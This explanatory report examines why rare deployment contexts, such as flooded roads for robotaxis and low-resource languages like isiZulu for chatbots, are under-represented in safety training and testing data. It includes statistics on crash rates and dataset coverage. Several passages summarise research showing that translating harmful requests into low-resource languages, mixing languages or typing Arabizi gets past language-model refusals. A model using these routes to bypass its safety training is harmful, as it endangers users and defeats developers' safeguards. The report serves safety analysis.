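# Rare deployment contexts that safety data for autonomous systems leave out

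## What a rare deployment context is

A deployment context is a set of conditions in which people use a system, such as a type of road, a language or a kind of user. Driverless cars and language models both learn from large collections of examples, and their developers test them on further examples. Some contexts make up a very small share of both the training and test examples, and a system can fail in them far more often than it does overall.

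One such context is a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to high water on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator to recall 3,791 driving systems. Nobody was hurt (The Next Web, 2026).

The other example is a user who writes to a chatbot in isiZulu. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful answers to 53% of harmful requests in isiZulu, but to under 1% of the English originals. Developers have since closed much of that gap. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that translating a request is now rarely enough to get a harmful answer, though safety scores in African languages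 are still lower than in English.

In both cases the safe thing was to stop, and the system carried on. GPT-4 could refuse the requests, since it did so in English, but it did not refuse them in another language. The car's failure is harder to explain because Waymo's filing gives no cause. Outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers had too few floods to train on, too few to test on, or some other problem.

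### The terms

Safety data are the data developers use to train a system to behave safely and to test whether it does. For a self-driving car, these are recorded drives, near misses and staged tests. For a language model, they are harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, and separate sets of test prompts.

Exposure is how much a system is used in a given context. Analysts can measure it in miles, trips, prompts or conversations. The choice of unit matters because long country roads, for example, may account for a large share of a fleet's miles but a small share of its trips.

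An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies the term to Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's scale of automation. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but a person must stay fully engaged. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some circumstances, and a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system doesn't need that person within its operating limits, and at Level 5 it has no such limits.

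Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is approved to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the standard definition from the engineering body SAE, which is the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". A developer who cannot show that a system is safe across the whole domain may need to narrow it, according to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*. Waymo narrowed its domain on the day of the flood by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

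Operators can forbid a rare context by narrowing the system's domain. This works well if they can predict the context, as they can with rain but not with a burst water main. Chatbots have no close equivalent. A provider may publish a list of supported languages, but users can still type in any other language.

As a working definition, a low-resource language is one with little digital text and little labelled data, whatever its number of speakers. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, found definitions based on politics and money, speakers and experts, data and tools, and how much say a community has in the technology. The most common criterion was lack of data. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) still found that the criteria "vary a lot". Marx and Dunaiski classify a language as low-resource if it makes up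 less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By their figures, isiZulu makes up 0.0011%.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Much of the evidence about jailbreaks in different languages comes from researchers acting as attackers. But an isiZulu speaker who wants nothing harmful relies on the same safety training, and has no reason to know that it may be weaker in her language.

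### Three meanings of "rare"

People use "rare" for at least three different situations, and what a developer can do about each is different.

Some events, such as flooded lanes and serious crashes, are rare everywhere. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put an average US driver's chance of a crash at about 1.9 in a million per mile, or one crash in roughly 530,000 miles. A fleet that drove as well as people do would need about 100 million miles, on average, to record one fatal crash. Ordinary driving therefore supplies very few examples of the events that matter most, and deploying more cars is a slow and expensive way to get them.

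Other conditions, such as rural roads and the use of Swahili or isiZulu, are ordinary for many people and scarce only in the data. In 2022, isiZulu was the main household language of 24.4% of South Africans, the largest share of any language, according to Stats SA's *South Africa's Evolving Cultural Landscape*. BusinessTech's *These are the most spoken languages in South Africa* puts the number at 15.13 million people. That is a little under 0.2% of the world's population, and more than 150 times the language's share of Common Crawl. The comparison is rough because Common Crawl counts only the main language a program detects on each page, which leaves out isiZulu passages on mostly English pages. But no plausible correction would close a gap that large. By contrast, English is the language of 49.7% of the websites that W3Techs (2026) could classify.

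This kind of rarity comes from where developers collected their data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines an "edge case" as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. His examples include heavy parkas in summer, and high-visibility vests if the training drives avoided construction zones. His own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. Developers can remedy this kind of rarity by going out and recording the missing cases.

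A rare context can also be an unusual combination of ordinary conditions. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which any decent training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

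Conditions can combine in many ways, and each combination can be much rarer than the conditions that form it. In a hypothetical example, three independent conditions each occur on 1% of trips. Any two occur together on one trip in 10,000, and all three on one in a million. Thirty such conditions make 4,060 possible trios, each with the same one-in-a-million chance. The same problem arises in testing language models. A test set may contain prompts in isiZulu and prompts from users in crisis but none from users in crisis writing in isiZulu. Developers can't collect data on every combination, so they depend on the system to generalize from familiar conditions to unfamiliar combinations of them.

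The categories overlap (a flooded lane on an unpaved road belongs to all of them), but separating them is useful because calling a case rare can be true in one sense and badly misleading in another. It is also better to measure how much of the data a context makes up separately from how often the system fails there. Koopman holds that, equipment defects aside, a driving system that makes a mistake has by definition met something it was under-trained on. This seems to go too far, because if every failure counts as evidence of scarce data, we can't ask whether scarce data causes failures.

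### What a rare context adds to the total

A short formula connects the two. Divide all use of a system into contexts that do not overlap. Let p(c) be the share of exposure that falls in context c, and r(c) the failure rate within it. The overall failure rate R is then

R = Σ p(c) × r(c), summed over all contexts c.

Each context contributes its failure rate to R, weighted by its share of real use. A test estimates R in the same way but weights each context by its share of the test set. If the two shares differ, the estimate is wrong even when the test measures every r(c) perfectly.

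The figures in this table are invented. The system fails once per million uses in common conditions, which make up 99% of use, and 50 times per million in a rare context that makes up the other 1%. The rare context makes up only 0.1% of the test set.

| Context | Failures per million uses | Share of real use | Adds to true rate | Share of test set | Adds to test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
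| Common | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Rare | 50 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.050 |
| Total | | | 1.49 | | 1.049 |

The true rate is 1.49 failures per million, and a third of those failures happen in the rare context, which makes up only 1% of use. The rate measured in the test is about 1.05, which is 30% too low.

Suppose the developer now halves the failure rate in common conditions but leaves the rate in the rare context unchanged. The true overall rate falls to just under 1 per million, and the rare context now causes half of all failures. The test gives a rate of 0.55 per million, which is 45% too low. The relative error therefore grows as the system improves, because the improvement is in the conditions that the test covers well.

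R counts a scraped bumper and a death as one failure each, so a full estimate of risk has to multiply each term by the harm a failure does. R is also an average over all users. Someone who speaks only isiZulu always uses the system in the rare context, and so faces 50 failures per million uses whatever R is.

Exposure is also uneven over time. Flooded streets may account for a tiny share of a fleet's driving in a year but most of it on one wet afternoon. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars blocked traffic during the same storm in November 2026 because they could not get through flooded streets. Because R averages failures over twelve months, it does not show that many of them can happen in one city at once.

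### Long tails and heavy tails

A graph of how often a system meets each kind of situation, ordered from most to least frequent, starts high, drops steeply and then stays close to zero for a long way. That last stretch is the long tail, made up of the many kinds of situation that are each rare. Liu and Feng complained in 2022 that the driving industry constantly talked about its "long-tail challenge" without ever defining it.

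A tail can be long without being very dangerous. It is heavy if its rare kinds add up to a large share of the total risk, however many of them the developer has already seen. Koopman treats the two words as near synonyms, but an invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a car meets something unusual every 1,000 miles. If there are 100 kinds of unusual thing, each turns up once per 100,000 miles. If there are ten million kinds, each turns up once per ten billion miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet in the first case has met every kind about a thousand times, and its engineers can work through the list. A fleet in the second case has had just as many unusual encounters, but nearly all of them were different, and it has yet to meet 99% of the kinds.

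Koopman uses the lottery as an illustration. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the results of a million tickets will almost certainly not include a grand prize. A program trained on those results would have no evidence that the grand prize exists, even though it is the reason people buy tickets. Severe crashes are similarly rare and consequential, but they are losses rather than wins.

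It is still an empirical question how heavy the tail of real driving is, and the answer depends partly on the car. A system that stops for anything solid in its lane can treat ten million kinds of obstacle as one. People usually manage when they meet something they have never seen before. Koopman doubts that machine learning can do the same in the foreseeable future, and thinks there may be too many rare events to catch.

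### Escape from training and escape from evaluation

A context can be missing from the training data, so the system never learns what to do there, or from the evaluation data, so nobody finds out whether the system can handle it.

Liu and Feng describe how rarity affects training. At each step of training a neural network, a program takes a batch of examples, works out how each would correct the network's settings, and applies the average correction. Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal ones and critical ones, such as crashes and near misses. The critical examples carry the useful signal, while the corrections from normal examples cancel out over time but still add noise. If corrections are about the same size in both groups, averaging over all the examples gives a result whose variance is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with only the critical ones, where ρ is the critical share.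 With one critical example in a million, that factor is a million. Discarding the normal examples would remove their noise, but someone first has to decide which examples are critical. Keeping only crashes is not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that the car handled correctly.

The argument applies better to floods and crashes than to languages. English examples teach a model something about refusing in isiZulu, so their corrections do not simply cancel out.

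A safety test can include a rare context and still miss its risks. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested models in ten African languages and often got replies too garbled or incomplete to help anyone. A scorer who looks only for harmful help would count those replies as safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) likewise warns that low measured harm in Yoruba often means the model did not understand the request. A later model that understands Yoruba better could comply with the same harmful requests.

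If a context is missing only from the training data, the system scores badly on it in testing, and the developer can act on the result. If it is missing only from the test data, the system may be safe in that context, but nobody can show that it is. The worst case is a context missing from both, which happens easily because developers often draw training and test data from the same pool. For example, if a fleet never recorded a flood, its data can't be used to train the system on floods or to test it on them.

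## How rare contexts drop out of training data

A rare context can drop out at any stage of collecting, preparing, and using training data. Cars or web crawlers collect the raw data, engineers choose what to keep, annotators label some of it, and the training objective determines how much each example counts. Later stages usually cannot restore a context that an earlier stage lost.

### Collection

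Researchers tend to record driving data near where they work. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that nearly every public dataset covered only one city, usually the streets around a university campus or a company site, and that most showed city driving in sunny daylight. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes from Germany and its neighbours, includes no scenes recorded at night, in winter or in bad weather, according to the list of datasets in *CROWD* (2026).

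Geographic coverage is just as narrow. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) examines 78 datasets on the visual side of road safety. Of these, 59 list the countries where they were recorded. China appears in 19, the United States in 18 and Germany in 14. Africa, South America and Central Asia do not appear, although low- and middle-income countries account for 92% of the world's road deaths. Coverage within countries is thin too. Of the 45 datasets that give a number of cities, 20 cover one city and only six cover more than ten. Five of the 78 are explicitly described as including rural areas.

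Crashes pose a different problem because nobody can plan to record one. Of the 16 accident datasets in the survey, 13 consist of footage from the internet and the other three come from simulators. Internet clips often lack details of where or in what conditions they were filmed, so the most valuable examples for safety are often the hardest to assign to a context.

Data may exist for the places left blank on this map, because Huang and colleagues picked datasets by task and could have missed general-purpose ones. For example, *Domain Generalization in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses recordings from Almaty, Kazakhstan. Yoo, Huang and colleagues searched much more widely in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026). They went through more than 26,000 papers that cite one of five well-known driving datasets and found over 640 that introduced a new real-world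 dataset. The recordings come from nearly 50 countries, on every inhabited continent.

Researchers overwhelmingly cite a handful of driving datasets, above all KITTI (recorded in Karlsruhe), nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and the Waymo Open Dataset. Yoo and colleagues admit that citations are an imperfect measure of use, but their explanation for the pattern is plausible. The other datasets are hard to find, often small, and incompatible in format, and some of the download links no longer work. Researchers who test on a famous dataset can also compare their results with everyone else's. A country can therefore be missing from the training data used in academic work even when someone has recorded a driving dataset there.

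Companies have far more data, but they collect it where they do business. In May 2026 Waymo served 11 metropolitan areas or regions, all in the United States. A robotaxi firm has little commercial reason to record rural roads in Southeast Asia, and as long as it doesn't operate there, the gap harms nobody. The gap becomes a problem when other people treat the resulting model as general. Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent driving model, on recordings of bad weather in northern Europe and of traffic in India. It misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to yield to. They give examples of these errors but no failure rates, so it is unclear how much worse the model does there than on familiar roads.

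### Selection

A fleet records far more than anyone can label or train on, and most of it is uneventful, so somebody has to decide which minutes to keep. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers did this for a public dataset of difficult driving. They tested their method on logs covering 6,391,012 miles. A program that combined hand-written rules with a language model that can interpret images kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted roughly 30% of that, leaving about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the original driving.

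The search used 11 preset categories. Nine cover construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris and special vehicles. "Spotlight" holds scenes that the researchers found by asking Google's Gemini model to look for particular objects. Xu and colleagues list search criteria for every category except the last, "Others".

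The criteria are quite specific. Those under "Cyclists", for instance, cover only a cyclist losing control nearby and an encounter with a group of cyclists. A lone cyclist riding without lights fits neither, and would enter the dataset only by meeting a criterion in another category. Flooded roads do have a criterion, under "Foreign Object Debris". Waymo's researchers had therefore listed floods months before the robotaxi drove into high water in San Antonio, so the failure can't be explained by the company never having thought of the hazard. However, the robotaxis' own training data may follow a different list.

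The 0.03% includes only driving that matched a rule and that a reviewer then confirmed was difficult. The reviewers saw only what the program had kept, so they could remove false alarms but could not recover anything it had missed. If the rules catch half of all difficult driving, the true share is 0.06%. Estimating the true share would require reviewing a sample of the 6.38 million miles that the program filtered out.

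Some of the misses will not be random. Waymo's rules run on automatic labels, which come from software that detects and tracks objects and predicts their movement. If that software fails to detect an object, no rule about the object can fire. Bad visibility makes such failures more likely, and a test by Yoo and colleagues on a separate set of images suggests the scale. They asked vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to label the weather in photographs from northern Europe. The best of three models recognized dense fog in 96 of 100 daytime images. It recognized light fog in 56 of 100 images by day but only 9 of 100 by night. The other two models recognized light fog in 4 and 5 of 100 night images. An engineer who used those labels to look for fog would miss over 90% of the lightly foggy nights and might conclude that they were very rare.

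Other teams define the long tail differently, so they include different scenes. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) present KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of a thousand nine-second scenes from south-west Germany, in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They chose some types of scene directly, such as accidents, roadworks and bad weather. For the rest, they ranked the conditions in nuScenes by frequency and treated everything beyond the most common 80% as long tail. About 88% of nuScenes is daytime driving, so night driving counts as long tail. Overtaking at over 100 km/h also counts, because the top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h.

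Neither condition is unusual on a German motorway. The rule identifies conditions missing from nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, and these are edge cases in Koopman's sense. This is useful to anyone using a model trained on nuScenes, but it does not show how often a car will meet these conditions or how dangerous they are.

For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people look through each of 423,798 images from 11 existing datasets, without any automatic selection. They searched for 90 kinds of rare object or scene, such as wheelchairs, donkeys, firefighters and open car doors. The work took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, must have used over 7,000 hours of labour. Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images (under 0.08%), and some appeared in fewer than 50.

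These figures are more reliable than counts from datasets already filtered for unusual content. In CODA, a well-known dataset of that kind, rare classes are often about ten times as frequent as in SearchAD. Embacher and colleagues also warn that filtering for preset objects can discard the hardest examples, such as small or distant ones, and that restoring them later means annotating the discarded images. Their own method solves this only for the 90 classes on their list.

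### Labels

A rare object in a saved camera image becomes a training example only after someone labels it. When a network learns to detect objects, the training program usually treats anything unlabeled as background. A missing label therefore harms training, because the program penalizes the network for detecting an object that is really there.

Huang and colleagues found many such gaps in labeling. GLARE, a dataset for reading traffic signs in low sun, labels one sign per image even where several are visible. In nuScenes, annotators left out some vehicles that the cameras show clearly, in part because no laser or radar point had landed on them. The labels that exist often cluster in a few classes. OpenLane covers 14 types of lane marking, but three of them account for about 90% of its labels.

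Coarse labels cause a loss that is harder to notice. Several datasets of unexpected obstacles put every obstacle in one class, "anomaly", so training doesn't distinguish a mattress from a deer. Cyclists often share a class with pedestrians. Many datasets that outline every car don't record the weather or the type of road, so their users can't count the examples from wet gravel roads or tell whether they have enough.

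### What the training objective weights

Suppose some examples from a rare context have made it this far. How much a model learns from them depends on the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. A common way to train driving software is to have it imitate human drivers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the usual objective as

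L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i), summed over all N examples.

Here s_i is a recorded situation and a_i is what the human driver did in it. The network, with settings θ, responds with π_θ(s_i), and ℓ is a penalty, or loss, that grows with the difference between the two. Grouping the examples by context gives

L = Σ q(c) × L(c), summed over all contexts c,

where L(c) is the average loss in context c and q(c) is that context's share of the training examples. This has the same form as the overall failure rate R, except that the weights are shares of a dataset and have no necessary connection with real use.

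If the average loss in a hypothetical dataset is 1 in common conditions and 20 in a rare context that supplies 0.1% of the data, the overall loss is 0.999 + 0.020, or 1.019. Eliminating every error in the rare context would lower the overall loss by 0.020. Reducing the loss in common conditions by 2% would lower it by the same amount. If the network cannot do both, the training objective does not favor eliminating the errors in the rare context.

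A large network can often learn both common and rare contexts, and then the example weights matter less. If some setting of its parameters brings the loss on every training example to zero, that setting is optimal under any weighting. The weights determine the outcome when the network is too small to fit every example, when training stops early, or when good behaviour in one context conflicts with good behaviour in another. For example, a car that slows down for every dark patch on the road will handle floods better but fresh asphalt worse.

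Normal examples also add noise, which Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Removing this noise can reduce the variance of training estimates by a factor of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of examples that are rare. To see why, let Y be the correction that a single example makes to one of the network's parameters, and let μ be its average over all the data. Averaging over a batch of n examples gives an estimate of μ with variance (E[Y²] − μ²)/n. Suppose the corrections from all normal examples are replaced with zero. If those corrections cancel out, μ stays the same. If corrections are about equally large in rare and normal examples, E[Y²] shrinks to about ρE[Y²]. The new variance is then about (ρE[Y²] − μ²)/n, which is at most ρ times the old one.

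Liu and Feng describe the noise as growing "exponentially" with rarity, but they measure rarity in powers of ten, so an event at one in a million has a rarity of 6. On an ordinary scale the growth is proportional. An event that is ten times rarer multiplies the variance by at least ten, provided that the variance of the critical-only estimate stays about the same. A driving system also has fewer dangerous moments as it gets safer, so it produces fewer of the examples it still needs.

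The theorem depends on the assumption that normal examples cancel out. This fits Liu and Feng's own case, a model that steers the surrounding traffic in a simulation to provoke mistakes in the car under test, because uneventful traffic contains almost no information about how to do that. The assumption fits less well when the model in training is the driver, since uneventful traffic contains a good deal of information about how to drive. Zeroing out the normal examples also doesn't make critical ones more common. At a rate of one in a million, only about one in every thousand batches of 1,000 examples will contain a critical example.

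### Reweighting and worst-group training

The obvious remedy is to make rare examples count for more, either by multiplying their loss by a weight or by sampling them more often. The two methods have much the same effect on average. Reweighting changes the objective to Σ w(c) × q(c) × L(c), where w(c) is the weight on context c.

Reweighting adds noise, since the result now depends heavily on a few examples. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. The table applies this formula to a million training examples, 1,000 of them from a rare context that makes up 1% of real use. The calculation assumes that corrections vary equally in both contexts.

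| Aim of the weighting | Weight on a rare example | Weight on a common example | Rare context's share of the objective | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| Match real use | 10 | 0.99 | 1% | about 925,000 |
| Equal say for both contexts | 500 | 0.50 | 50% | about 4,000 |

Matching the data to real use loses little information here, but weighting both contexts equally leaves a million examples about as informative as 4,000. One mislabelled image from the rare context then does as much damage as a thousand mislabelled common ones, and the network may memorize the 1,000 rare examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. The imbalance here is about a thousand to one, which is roughly the limit of existing methods. According to Liu and Feng, rebalancing and similar techniques usually work for ratios below 10³, but the ratio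 in safety-critical driving often exceeds 10⁶.

Worst-group training goes further and minimizes the largest L(c) among the contexts instead of the average, so the score improves only when the model gets better in the context where it does worst. In practice, a program measures the loss in each context, shifts weight towards the worst one, updates the network and repeats. In the earlier example, with losses of 1 and 20, nearly all the weight would go to the rare context until its loss had fallen to the level of the other.

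This method protects small groups that would count for little in an average, but it has several drawbacks. It usually needs a context label on every training example, which many driving datasets lack. Someone must also choose the groups in advance, so a context that nobody listed gets no protection. Finer groups would help, but most combinations of conditions would have few examples or none. Performance in common conditions may fall, and since those conditions make up most of the exposure, total harm could rise. Finally, if even a perfect driver could not predict what happens in dense fog, the loss there stays high, and the method keeps giving fog extra weight, which leaves less for contexts where the model could still improve.

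Neither method helps with a context that has no examples, because there is nothing to weight. The alternative is to find more examples, as Waymo's researchers did. Xu and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a score from 0 to 10 that compares a model's planned path with paths that human raters have graded. On difficult scenes, further training on their mined clips raised a model's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding images from more cameras and letting the model sample several plans raised it to 7.39. The gain from the rare clips is small, but the training set had only 2,037 of them, and the score never goes below 4, which compresses differences.

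### The same stages for text

Language models learn first from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and a rare language can drop out at each of the same stages as in driving. But a robotaxi company gathers data in a city before it carries passengers there, while a chatbot is in use in Pashto as soon as somebody types a question in it.

Common Crawl holds little text in languages such as isiZulu, and how much of that text ends up in a dataset depends on who processes the crawl. *PashtoCorp* (2026) compares collections of text in Pashto, a major language of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Among multilingual collections, MADLAD-400 has about 4,000 Pashto documents and FineWeb2 has 484,000. PashtoCorp itself has 2.8 million. A developer who used MADLAD-400 might reasonably think that Pashto speakers hardly write online.

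Much of the damage happens when a program sorts pages by language. Even an accurate program does badly on a rare language, because the pages it wrongly assigns to that language can outnumber the genuine ones. If 10,000 of a billion pages are in the rare language, a program that recognizes 95% of those and wrongly assigns one in 10,000 of the other pages to the language will collect 9,500 genuine pages and about 100,000 false ones, so 91% of the collection will be in the wrong language. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that text from a closely related larger language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's data. Most of the roughly 1,900 languages it checked were nearly clean, but in about a third of the languages checked, more than 10% of documents contained none of the words typical of the language.

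A label such as "Yiddish" on part of a text collection is weak evidence that the text is Yiddish. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examines the Yiddish portion of mC4, a popular multilingual collection, finds noise, machine translation and text in other languages, and builds a new collection instead.

Quality filters come next, and developers designed many of them for English. A filter may require lines to end in punctuation, which people often leave out of informal Arabic online, so *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) drops that requirement for Arabic. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai collection, also had to adapt its English filters, after three language-identification programs failed on Thai text. The adapted Thai filter discards documents under 200 words because most of the short ones in a sample were low in quality or came from gambling and pornography sites, but this also removes any short,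 ordinary Thai messages.

Filters also remove text that mixes languages, which is how many bilingual people write. *PashtoCorp* discards documents in which less than 70% of the words are in Pashto script, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* sets a similar minimum for Arabic script. The second rule would exclude Arabizi, Arabic typed in Latin letters, which is common. Mixed languages and Arabizi are both known ways to get past a model's refusals, according to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025). The only link between the filters and these failures may be that such text is scarce in general, but the filters certainly make it scarcer.

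Developers of language models face the weighting problem too, because the usual training objective is also an average, taken over words or pieces of words. To change the weighting, they can repeat text from languages with little data or cut text from languages with a lot. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a South African collection whose builders considered balancing the country's eleven official written languages but left the proportions unchanged to keep as much good text as possible. They had so little data that cutting text to balance the languages would have been a serious loss.

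The last stage is safety training. Besides example refusals, developers use preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one people (or another model) judged better. Most of this material is in English or Chinese, according to Yong and colleagues. They also looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language for only five. They may have done such work on some of the others without reporting it. Machine translation can produce safety data in more languages cheaply, but it often loses harms that are specific to a culture, such as an insult that becomes an innocent word in English.

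Researchers have not made up for the shortage. Yong and colleagues read nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops of 2020 to 2024, all with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and discarded 28% as irrelevant. Of the remaining papers from 2020, six studied only English and one studied any other language. In 2024 the numbers were 118 and 35. Yong and colleagues call this a widening gap, and the difference did grow from 5 papers to 83. English-only work fell from 86% to 77% of the total, but seven papers in 2020 are too few to establish a trend.

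Paper counts also overstate how much smaller languages are studied. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English, and Afrikaans appears only in a single paper that covers about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers don't state which language they studied, so a reader who wants to know whether a safety method works in Swahili may not learn that it hasn't been tested.

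## How average safety figures hide weak contexts

Testing reveals a weak context only if the system encounters it often enough to fail there. Observing fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and observing them in a context that makes up a small share of driving takes many times more.

### How many miles show that a harm is rare

If every mile carries the same small chance p of a death, independently of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when pn = −ln(0.05), or about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, n miles without a death would occur less than 5% of the time. An engineer with such a record can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives only an upper limit, so 3,000 miles without a death are compatible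 with a rate of one death per 1,000 miles and also with a rate of zero.

The first well-known use of this reasoning for driverless cars was Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless fleet was no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

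That figure assumes no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, and the requirement to some 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes far more miles than putting a ceiling on it. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths, and a developer has to count about 96 to get within 20% of the true rate. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would need even more, because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

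The US traffic death rate that autonomous systems are measured against has also fallen, from 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023 to a projected 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). A system would need about 240 million death-free miles to show that it matches the 2023 rate, and about 273 million for the 2025 rate. The rate for the first half of 2026 was lower still, at 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, but the first half of the year is usually safer than the second.

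A fleet must drive all these miles in the context in question. If that context makes up 1% of its driving, the fleet must drive a hundred times that distance in total. The table applies the rule of three to three kinds of harm, for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The death rate is the national rate for 2025, and the other two rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on city streets.

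| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without that harm | Fleet miles needed for a 1% context | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million | 27 billion | about 130 years |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 1.4 billion | about 7 years |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 80 million | about 20 weeks |

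Road testing can therefore say something useful about minor injuries in a fairly rare context, but almost nothing about deaths there.

### Waymo's record

Waymo regularly updates the crash figures it publishes online. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. Three months earlier, at just over 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 94%.

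The human benchmark starts from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, both cars and their miles count in the human data, but a collision involving a robotaxi normally includes only one car from the fleet. Nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with the lower number would make them look much worse than they are.

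People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

Waymo's record is very good. Based on Waymo's numbers, human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over those miles. Its cars had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, allowing for the margin of error in so small a count. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re separately compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

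Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and an empty car has fewer people in it to injure. This probably doesn't explain the drop in injury crashes, because airbag crashes are down just as much, and Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can redo the calculation. But much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations for this reason.

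### What the record leaves out

The comparison covers surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It leaves out eight of the 13 metropolitan areas where Waymo was carrying passengers by September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*). It also leaves out snow, since none of the five areas gets much, and rural roads, where the death rate per mile is higher.

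Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. The 95% figure is compatible with the regulators' concern because the two are about different roads.

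Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths either. It says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes where it operates.

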